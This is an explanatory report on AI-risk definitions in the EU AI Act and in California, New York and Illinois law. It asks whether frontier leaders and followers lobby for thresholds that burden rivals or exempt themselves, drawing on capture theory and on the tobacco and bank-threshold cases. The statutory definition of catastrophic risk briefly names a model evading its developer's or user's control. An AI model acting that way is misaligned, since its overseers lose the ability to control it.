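# Do leading and lagging AI developers favor different definitions of AI risk?

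## What a definition of AI risk decides, and what it means to lead or lag

The definitions in a law on advanced AI determine which models and companies the law covers and which harms it is meant to prevent. A company inside the definition has to write safety plans, report accidents and, in Illinois from 2028, hire outside auditors, while a company just outside it has few or no such duties. In the European Union, fines for a breach can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission has been able to impose such fines on makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

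Companies and governments therefore argue over the wording of the definition. Some build or host the best models, and others are trying to catch up. Does that difference explain which definitions they favor?

### Some vocabulary

Most of these laws concern what the EU calls general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, like the language models behind chatbots. American statutes use "foundation model" for much the same thing, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as equivalent. A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable of its time, but each law defines the term in its own way.

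Lawmakers usually draw that line in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. Training a model means repeatedly passing data through it and adjusting its parameters (the internal numbers, also called weights). The total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute. The European Commission estimates that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros.

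Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, developers reward it for solving problems, writing code or behaving as a helpful assistant. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, so it matters whether a law counts the operations those techniques use.

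Two more terms come up in nearly every dispute. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A company that distills can get a smaller model of similar ability without repeating the original training run, so a rule that counts only training operations may miss the smaller model.

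### Four choices inside a definition

Anyone defining AI risk has to choose the quantity to measure, the cut-off, the unit to regulate (models, companies or uses) and the harms that count. People who agree on three of these can still disagree strongly about the fourth.

Training compute is the usual quantity, partly because a developer can work it out before training starts. The EU also allows classification by tested capability, and Bommasani and colleagues mention counting a model's users. New York's legislators switched quantities within months of passing their law. The original version defined "large developers" as those that had spent over $100 million training their frontier models, with at least one model costing over $5 million. The amended version uses company revenue instead, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. A young laboratory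 that spends $150 million training a very large model and sells almost nothing would have been in the top tier under the original version, but now has the lighter duties. The exception is a laboratory owned by a rich parent company, because affiliates' revenue counts too.

A fixed compute threshold covers the leading developers first and reaches the followers later, even if the law doesn't change. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) puts the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at a handful in mid-2026, with about 30 projected by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) already expected tens of models to cross the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 within months. A company that accepted a threshold in 2023 may therefore have good reason to oppose the same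 threshold now.

A cut-off can also move with the field. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Read literally, that test stops covering developers once they fall behind. The 10^25 figure is only a presumption that a model meets the test. A follower can therefore train a model that is presumed to meet the test because it crosses 10^25, but that fails the test itself because it is nowhere near the frontier.

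Laws also differ in the unit they regulate. The EU attaches its duties to particular models and, through them, to their providers. The American state laws combine a test for the model with a test for the company's size. Other rules apply to uses. Utah, for example, requires chatbots in various applications to identify themselves as artificial. The choice of unit determines whether the burden of compliance falls only on the developer or also on its customers. In New York, firms that only use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the EU, a firm that modifies someone else's model can itself become a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used for the original, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's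 *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The most important part of a definition of AI risk is which harms it covers. The state laws of California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

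The EU's definition of "systemic risk" is much broader. It covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", provided they stem from the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale. (Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" differently, for effects such as disruption of labor markets.) The list of harms determines which developers bear the burden of regulation almost as surely as the compute threshold does. Only a very capable model can give expert help with a pathogen, but a mediocre model with a hundred million users can cause plenty of fraud and biased decisions.

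### The lines now in law

The thresholds below come from *Article 51* of the EU AI Act; *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

| Law | Compute line | Who carries the heavier duties | Harms covered |
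|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, a general-purpose model presumptively poses systemic risk | Providers of models with systemic risk | Health, safety, security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Frontier developers with group revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
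| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | As in California, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | As in California |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP is the threshold for systemic risk, though the law firm Crowell & Moring mistakenly describes it as the threshold for regulating a "general-purpose AI model". The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP to indicate whether a model is general-purpose. Freshfields notes that the draft guidelines had set this lower threshold at 10^22, and that exceeding it is not conclusive. For example, a model above it that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific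 panel, and it can amend the 10^25 threshold.

All three American laws count the operations used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The companies above $500 million must also publish a full safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists 1 January 2027 as the Illinois act's effective date.

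California law already treats how close a developer is to the frontier of AI capability as a legal criterion, though it doesn't explain how to measure this. In the statute's findings, the legislature calls for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027, a state department must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that they still apply to developers at the frontier.

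### Measuring who leads

In this report, a leader is a developer at or near the best current capability, and a follower is one that is measurably behind, though that gap is hard to measure.

The most direct measure of which developers lead is a benchmark index. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A page of notes titled *Epoch AI* describes the method, item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. The scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, so two companies a couple of points apart are effectively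 tied.

An index can also express the gap in months, based on when the leader first reached the follower's best score. People like this number because it is easy to picture, but the same gap in months can represent different gaps in points. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. At the faster pace, a follower who stays six months behind trails by nearly twice as many points.

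Training compute was long the natural proxy for capability, and most of the thresholds are based on it, but it has become less reliable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed figures on how Anthropic, a leading American developer, trains its Claude models. According to the passage quoted in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), most of these frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. The post adds that the total includes reinforcement learning, according to a later clarification. One reply points out that Anthropic's very largest models could still have used more.

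The state laws, by comparison, treat a company as a frontier developer once it does one training run above 10^26 operations, but require a transparency report only for each *frontier model*, meaning each model above that threshold. A Claude model that advanced the state of the art with less compute would fall outside that duty, even though the definition is meant to identify the frontier.

Kaplan's article answered a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, to set common limits for developers based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Lower is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reproduces some of the numbers, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of the index:

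| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is clearly the best of the four models by loss but third by capability. Much of this difference comes from reinforcement learning, which made o1 and o3 far better at solving problems in a way that loss doesn't measure. Loss is even harder to compare across companies, because each developer computes it with its own code and outsiders can compare only the slopes. Anthropic's scores, which rely on private benchmarks, don't match Epoch AI's public ones either. The two companies that disagree here about the right measure are both leaders.

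Revenue gives yet another ranking. Amazon and Meta sell far more than Anthropic or OpenAI but have weaker models. It is reasonable to use revenue to identify companies that can afford compliance, but it is a poor measure of who is ahead.

At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fairly clearly have the most capable publicly available models. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. Meta, xAI, Amazon and the French company Mistral also trail the three leaders, but their order is much less certain, and no important conclusion should depend on it. Positions also change over time. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues named models from Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent as examples of the frontier. Some of these companies may have slipped since, or the list may have been generous.

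### The question, stated precisely

For each of the four choices, the question is whether an actor's capability position alone predicts better than chance which option it will argue for, and which way the relationship runs. A leader might want a low compute threshold, with clauses on distillation and open weights, so that the rules cover the actors behind it. Or it might want a high threshold and light duties, since the definition will cover it wherever the threshold is set. A follower might want the threshold just above its own largest model. Position may also predict nothing once other facts about the actor are known.

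That last possibility is worth taking seriously because leaders and followers also differ in other ways. The three leaders are American and keep their best models closed. Many of the followers release open weights, and several are Chinese or European. When a follower objects to a rule on open-weight models, the reason may be its place in the race or its business model. Cases that separate position from these other differences are more informative, such as a leader and a follower with the same business model, or a company whose position changed, where we can check whether its arguments changed too.

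Motives are even harder to infer from a policy demand. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed to raise the EU's 10^25 threshold to ease the burden on local firms. A higher threshold would spare European developers, but it would also make the rules fall more heavily on the American companies ahead of them. Backers who cared about either effect would make the same demand.

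## The view that definitions are used to burden rivals

One explanation for these fights over wording, the rival-burden account, is that a definition can cost competitors money, so actors favor definitions that burden their rivals more than themselves. The French and German push for a higher EU threshold can be read this way.

The idea is much older than AI. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle recounts that the weavers of London obtained a clause in the thirteenth-century Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the realm to have the dimensions of London cloth. A weaver in another town could then break the law by making good cloth of a different size.

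### Why a firm might want regulation

The modern theory comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, whose *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. Stigler argued that an industry with enough influence to get favors from the state would not simply ask for cash, because new firms would enter to claim a share. A rule that keeps new firms out avoids this problem, so he expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. He also expected industries to try to suppress substitutes, as butter producers would like to do with margarine.

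His main example was state limits on truck weight. By the early 1930s, trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railroad. The number of stations a truck served had no obvious bearing on how much it wore down the road.

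Stigler then compared the states and found that limits were stricter where rail hauls were short (which made trucks a bigger threat), where farmers had fewer trucks, and where the roads were worse. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. But bad roads are also a legitimate public reason to restrict heavy trucks, so Stigler's data don't show an industry simply getting its way. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Most people now call the phenomenon "regulatory capture". Carrigan and Coglianese's chapter on the article, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, points out that Stigler never uses that phrase in it.

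*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a leading firm might accept a rule that also applies to itself. A firm that cuts prices to drive out a competitor loses money on every sale, and the biggest seller loses the most. Raising the competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor stays in business, because a rival with higher costs produces less, which lets the leader charge more or sell more. In the paper's example, a mandatory product standard can shut out rivals at almost no cost to the leader.

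Their model has one dominant firm that sets the price and many small rivals that follow it. The dominant firm profits if the rule raises the price it can charge by more than its own average cost. Working this out from their equations gives the condition

$$\frac{\Delta AC}{\Delta MC} < \frac{1}{1+\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_s}}$$

where ΔAC is the rise in the leader's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in what it costs rivals to produce one more unit, and σ is the leader's market share. The two elasticities measure how strongly customers cut back when the price rises (ε) and how strongly rivals expand (ε_s). With a market share of 60%, ε = 1 and ε_s = 2, the right-hand side is about 0.44. The leader then comes out ahead if the rule adds less than 44 cents to its average cost for every dollar it adds to its rivals' marginal cost.

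Many duties in AI laws don't fit this condition well. A safety framework or a yearly audit costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it barely changes the cost of serving one more customer. Fixed costs like these hurt rivals instead by making small firms quit or never start. The revenue test in the American state laws weakens this effect.

Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered an explanation for why the public would go along. When he had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government, he was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He compared the support for such rules to the coalition behind laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and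 bootleggers support them because they shut down the legal competition. Yandle thought such coalitions did best when there was a serious public concern to address.

AI risk is a very serious public concern. A biologist worried about pandemics and a company worried about a cheaper competitor could easily support the same threshold. The biologist's sincerity is no evidence about the company's motives, and the biologist could still be right about the risk even if the company profits from the threshold.

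### The charge against AI companies

David Sacks, an investor and the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026, makes the accusation most bluntly. He says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses fear of AI to obtain strict regulation that only Anthropic can easily comply with, which would eliminate startups and open-source competitors. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* (Kahn, 2026) reports the charge and Amodei's denial.

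A month later, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down if they were so worried. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to what he said they wanted in return, namely a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would supersede product liability. His challenge is partly fair, because a company does not need anyone's permission to slow itself down. But a company that honestly fears the technology also has a reason to want its rivals restricted, since slowing down alone may just give them the lead.

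Others, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had made similar charges in 2023. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites both as examples of corporate actors whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and Meta was releasing the weights of its models, so strict rules for developers could have hurt either of them. The LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture* is named for this tactic, in which an industry alleges regulatory capture in order to defeat regulation. If the rival-burden account is right, it should apply to companies that oppose rules as well as to those that ask for them.

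Dean Ball, a policy researcher, makes a more careful argument from public-choice economics, which treats a regulator as a group of people with their own incentives. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he argues that regulated firms often shape the rules without any corruption, because officials defer to the firms' better understanding of the technology. He also warns that a fixed threshold eventually covers smaller firms, which may be unable to comply.

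But Ball concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulation to keep competitors out. He worries at least as much about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who could use a central AI regulator to hold back a technology that competes with them. AI developers would then be in the position of the margarine makers in Stigler's example. The obvious definition of AI risk for these groups would include harm from unlicensed professional advice, and that definition would burden leading and lagging developers alike.

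Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes the more conventional prediction that laws written specifically for AI will entrench incumbents, because a few large firms get the benefits while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. His examples are Google and Facebook. But the economic theory is about firms that dominate a market, and a dominant firm, like Facebook's owner Meta, can still lag in AI capability.

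### What the account predicts

A small model makes the predictions clearer. Suppose that a compute threshold T covers every developer whose training compute is at least T. A developer pays a compliance cost *c* if the rule covers it, and gains *g* for each rival that the rule covers:

payoff = *g* × (number of rivals covered) − *c* (only if covered itself)

This example has three developers whose largest training runs used 10^26.5, 10^25.5 and 10^24.5 FLOP, and it assumes for now that more compute means more capability. The table sets *g* at 1 and *c* at 3. The last column shows how the leader fares if compliance costs it only 1.

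| Where T lies | Leader (10^26.5) | Middle developer (10^25.5) | Smallest developer (10^24.5) | Leader with low costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 10^25.5 and 10^26.5 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Between 10^24.5 and 10^25.5 | −2 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Below 10^24.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A follower can burden the leader without burdening itself by getting lawmakers to set the threshold T between its own largest model and the leader's. The American threshold of 10^26 covers the leader and exempts both followers in the table, while the EU's 10^25 exempts only the smallest developer. Followers therefore shouldn't be expected to agree with each other. Each would like the threshold just above its own largest model, so the middle developer wants 10^26 and the smallest wants 10^25.

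The leader can't burden its rivals without burdening itself, because any threshold that covers a follower also covers the leader. It therefore gains only if the benefit from its rivals' burden exceeds its own compliance cost. It prefers no rule at a cost of 3 and the lowest available threshold at a cost of 1, so it doesn't favor a middle threshold in either case. Costs could be as low as 1 for a company that already does what the law would require, or that can spread the expense over a lot of revenue.

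The leader's choice also depends on what it expects to happen if it opposes regulation. If it is convinced that some rule covering it will pass anyway, the top row of the table is no longer an option, and the leader does better with each additional rival covered, whatever compliance costs. A company could therefore switch from opposing all regulation to demanding rules for everybody only because its view of the politics changed.

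According to Kahn, Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the regulations it has favored exempt companies below some level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. In the model, a leader that asks for a threshold covering only itself has chosen the option that is worst for it. If Amodei's description is accurate, this counts against the simple version of the account.

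It doesn't settle the matter, because the model assumes that every rival is worth the same to the leader. Anthropic's most serious competitors are OpenAI and Google, and a rule that exempts small firms still covers both. The exemption could also be necessary to pass any law. Stigler noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the petroleum they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%.

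The model also shows how to distinguish the rival-burden account from a simple wish to avoid regulation. Suppose lawmakers consider raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. The smallest developer is exempt either way, so it has no reason to care if it only wants to avoid compliance. But it should object if it wants to burden its rivals, because the change would exempt the middle developer. Spending money to lobby over a threshold far above a company's own models is therefore better evidence for the rival-burden account than asking for an exemption.

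The argument so far assumes that the most capable developer also uses the most compute. Suppose instead that it trains with 10^25.5 FLOP, while a less capable rival needs 10^26.5. At a threshold of T = 10^26, the leader is exempt and the rival has to comply, so the leader gets the advantage that followers had before. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic suggest that this could happen, although a single larger training run would bring the company under the American laws.

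The same reasoning applies to measures other than compute. An actor that wants to burden its rivals should favor whichever measure gives it a low score and them a high one. An efficient leader should favor compute thresholds, while a follower that uses a lot of compute for mediocre results should favor capability tests. A prediction about leaders and followers therefore has to specify the measure, because otherwise almost any position a company takes could be made to fit the prediction afterwards.

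### What policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States. They asked what regulatory capture would look like in AI and how companies try to influence policy. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts named these channels most often:

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
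|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Managing what information officials get | 9 |
| Status, including a reputation for technical expertise | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting matters most for definitions, because a company that shapes which AI harms policymakers see as important may never have to argue about a threshold. One British expert described companies hosting workshops for policymakers to do this.

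The counts show which channels the experts considered important, not how often companies used them or whether they changed any law. Most of the experts didn't think that companies had captured US AI policy at that point. Researchers at Edinburgh and three other universities have since used news coverage to compile a longer catalog of methods, with 27 patterns of corporate influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

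The interviews give little support to the view that developers are trying to burden rivals. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One said that developers weren't yet trying to build regulatory moats because they hadn't yet commercialized their products successfully. Kahn reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, so that reason no longer applies.

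The other doubter said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is a better argument, but it holds only for developers near the frontier. The smallest developer in the model uses about a third of the compute that the European Commission estimates would cost tens of millions of euros, so a compliance department would be a real expense for it.

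A former congressional staffer's view came closest to Salop and Scheffman's argument. The staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new compliance spending while their competitors have to catch up. Such companies correspond to the low-cost leader in the last column of the table.

### Philip Morris asks for regulation

The tobacco industry provides much better evidence about what a market leader wanted. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, had fought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to the Supreme Court to stop it from regulating tobacco. In February 2000, the company decided to pursue FDA regulation instead. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) describes the confusion that followed. A lobbyist for one competitor said of Philip Morris, "I find their positions to be nuts."

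Philip Morris wanted particular wording and helped write bills. One draft failed to shield the company from certain damages under state law. The company's chief lobbyist told colleagues he had warned congressional staff that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill that bill and any other like it.

Barker studied a version of the bill that the House passed in 2008 but never became law. It would have let the FDA regulate what goes into cigarettes, but only Congress could have banned them or eliminated nicotine. It would also have banned artificial flavorings, except menthol, and let the FDA restrict advertising. Advertising restrictions tend to help brands that smokers already know. Stigler had similarly expected limits on mutual funds' selling expenses to hold back small funds.

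The House passed a successor bill in April 2009 (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Tobacco Regulation*, 2009). In May, Philip Morris was lobbying for it alongside anti-smoking activists, according to *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris* (Higgins, 2009). President Obama signed it in June. The morning after the signing, Philip Morris, which then had more than half of the US cigarette market, announced its support for federal regulation on its home page (Washington Examiner, *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*, 2009). Its competitors did not support the law and complained that it would help the market leader solidify its position, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*.

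This fits the bottom row of the table, where the leader accepts a rule because the rule also covers everyone else. The evidence consists of internal company documents, a record of who helped with the drafting, and objections rivals made at the time. Evidence of this kind is mostly missing for AI.

Even so, burdening rivals may not have been the main motive. Barker cites research suggesting that Philip Morris saw regulation as a way to repair its terrible public image. The company may also have expected regulation eventually and wanted to help write it. Barker compares this to the railroads, which resisted federal regulation in the nineteenth century until they decided it was inevitable and then worked to shape it. People cite Philip Morris because the case fits the theory so well, so we can't infer from it how often market leaders behave this way.

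### When a rule helps a firm and is still right

The usual reply to Sacks is that safety regulation doesn't have to end in capture. Kahn, for example, argues this about licensing and adds that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. The reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the weaker charge that rules with real health or safety benefits can still reduce competition. Sam Peltzman, an economist who has reassessed Stigler's theory, makes this point. According to the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), his examples include the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford much more easily than small innovators. Another is the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer and led many smaller banks to exit.

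A company's gain from a rule is a reason to look at the rule more closely, and perhaps to lighten the load on smaller firms, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad. Few people would abolish drug trials because Pfizer can afford them. Wei and colleagues define capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so a critic who calls an AI threshold capture would have to show both.

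The Texas truck limits fail this test easily, since nobody could justify halving a truck's load because of a second railroad station. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is much harder to judge. The largest training runs may well produce the most dangerous models, and if they do, a threshold that covers them makes sense whichever company lobbied for it.

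## The view that actors mainly try to stay outside the rules

A company may lobby over a definition simply to avoid the cost of complying. According to the self-exemption account, actors favor definitions that leave them out, and any harm to competitors is incidental.

In the model of three developers, this means setting *g*, the gain from each rival that the rule covers, to zero. A developer then loses *c* if the rule covers it and otherwise doesn't care where the threshold T lies. The two accounts predict these preferences:

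| Developer (largest training run) | Wants only to avoid its own costs | Also gains from rivals' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Leader (10^26.5) | No rule, or T above 10^26.5 | No rule if compliance is expensive, the lowest T if it is cheap |
| Middle developer (10^25.5) | No rule, or any T above 10^25.5 | T between 10^25.5 and 10^26.5 |
| Smallest developer (10^24.5) | No rule, or any T above 10^24.5 | T between 10^24.5 and 10^25.5 |

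A threshold just above its own largest model suits a lagging developer whether it wants to restrict the leaders or only to avoid the rules itself, so asking for one reveals little about its motive. Even a company that would be equally happy with no rule has a practical reason to ask for an exemption, because lawmakers who are determined to regulate somebody will grant a small exemption more readily than a repeal. It would probably ask for a somewhat higher threshold than its current model needs, since its next model will be larger.

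Followers' motives become clearer when someone proposes repealing the rule. A middle developer that cares only about its own costs should accept repeal as readily as a threshold of 10^26, but one that benefits from the leader's burden should defend the rule. When some rule is certain to pass, a leader that wants to burden its rivals will push for broad coverage, while a leader that cares only about its own costs will argue for lighter duties.

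### Business model and the supply chain

A company can also avoid a duty by persuading lawmakers to place it on someone else. Suppose a hospital buys access to a language model to summarize patient records, and a summary leaves out an allergy. The law could require the model's maker to test for such errors, or require the hospital, as the deployer, to check each summary. The maker will argue that only the hospital knows how it uses the model, and the hospital will reply that only the maker can fix the model. Both arguments are reasonable, and each party would save money if lawmakers accepted its argument.

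A model maker therefore has a reason to want legal duties to fall on deployers, whether it leads or lags, and Google and Microsoft pressed for this while the EU was drafting its AI Act. Deployers have a reason to want those duties to fall on model makers. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes fierce lobbying by large technology companies once the act looked likely to cover general-purpose AI at all.

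After release, developers of open-weight models can't withdraw the model, see what people do with it or stop anyone from removing its safeguards. A closed developer can fulfill a duty to monitor use by spending some money, but an open-weight developer would have to give up open release. The open-weight developer will therefore want an exemption for open models wherever the compute threshold is set.

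Companies can use contracts to shift some of the burdens that the law assigns. A developer that has to run expensive tests can charge its customers more, and a deployer that is liable for errors can demand a guarantee from the developer. But a developer that gives its model away has no price to raise, so it should care more than a closed developer about whether the law puts the duty on developers or deployers.

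A developer's business model could therefore explain much of the apparent effect of leading or lagging in capability. If so, a leading and a lagging developer should make the same demand if both sell closed models, and two equally capable developers should disagree if only one releases its weights. The prediction is less clear for companies such as Amazon and Google, which build models, host other companies' models and use AI in their own products.

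### The $50 billion line for American banks

American bank regulation has a simple numerical threshold that has been the subject of years of lobbying. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. These companies had to undergo stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession, and write "living wills" explaining how they could be wound down safely. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*, from December 2017, lists 38 banks above the threshold, from JPMorgan Chase with almost $2.6 trillion down to CIT with $50 billion. The list has no natural gap between the banks that threaten the financial system and those that don't.

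The smaller banks covered by the rules for "systemically important financial institutions" (SIFIs) wanted to be exempt. They formed a Regional Bank Coalition to remove the $50 billion asset threshold, as American Banker's *Regional Banks Form Trade Group in Fight Over SIFI Threshold* reports. Lobbyists for several of them proposed judging banks by their complexity and connections to other firms as well as their size. Harris Simmons, the head of Zions, which had $65 billion in assets and was one of the smallest SIFIs, spoke for the coalition at a hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Fostering Economic Growth* (2017).

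That November, senators from both parties agreed to raise the threshold to $250 billion, and Congress passed the change in May 2018. Fox Business' *Senate Lawmakers Reach Deal to Ease Post-Crisis Bank Rules* reported that the number of closely supervised banks could fall from 38 to 12. Banks between $100 billion and $250 billion still faced periodic stress tests, and the Federal Reserve could apply other rules to them if it saw a risk.

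Each bank's request depended closely on its size. U.S. Bancorp, with about $459 billion, and PNC, with about $372 billion, would remain above the new threshold, and they wanted regulators to judge how risky each bank was instead of using any size threshold. U.S. Bancorp's chief financial officer asked, "$50 billion? $250 billion? Why is that number any better than another?" No plausible threshold could exempt the very largest banks. Greg Baer, whose association represented 25 large and regional banks, told the senators that "the answer to a bad rule is not to apply it to fewer people". He wanted many of the rules loosened, though he agreed that some made sense only for the largest banks.

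All this fits the self-exemption account well. Some evidence also counts against the idea that the regional banks were trying to burden Wall Street. Simmons called the Treasury Department's reform plan "a great blueprint", even though the *Wall Street Journal* had described how much it would benefit the top Wall Street banks, as Senator Sherrod Brown pointed out at the hearing. A regional bank that wanted to keep its bigger competitors under strict rules should have objected to those parts of the plan, but it may have accepted them to secure an alliance. Saule Omarova, a law professor at Cornell, told the senators that the big banks were deliberately aligning themselves with smaller ones because smaller banks made more sympathetic petitioners.

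One piece of evidence against this view is a comment by a lobbyist for a bank that would stay above $250 billion, who said, "We would rather see no bill than this bill," according to PYMNTS's *Banks Continue To Search For Regulatory Relief*. The bill didn't add to such a bank's duties, so a bank that cared only about its own costs had no reason to prefer the old law. But these banks complained that their smaller competitors would escape burdens they still had to carry. The lobbyist may also have feared that once Congress had passed something, it wouldn't return to the subject for years. The bank didn't oppose the bill in the end. The record suggests that banks first tried to get themselves out of the rules, and that those that failed did mind which other banks got out.

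The Federal Reserve is drafting higher thresholds again, according to 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The top tier, which now begins at $700 billion, would begin at about $1 trillion. U.S. Bancorp and PNC are among the banks closest to $700 billion, and this time a higher threshold would help them. A U.S. Bancorp spokesperson defended the idea by pointing to seven years of economic growth. That is a fair argument, since a fixed dollar threshold covers more banks as the economy grows, but the bank had seen little merit in any threshold when the one proposed didn't help it.

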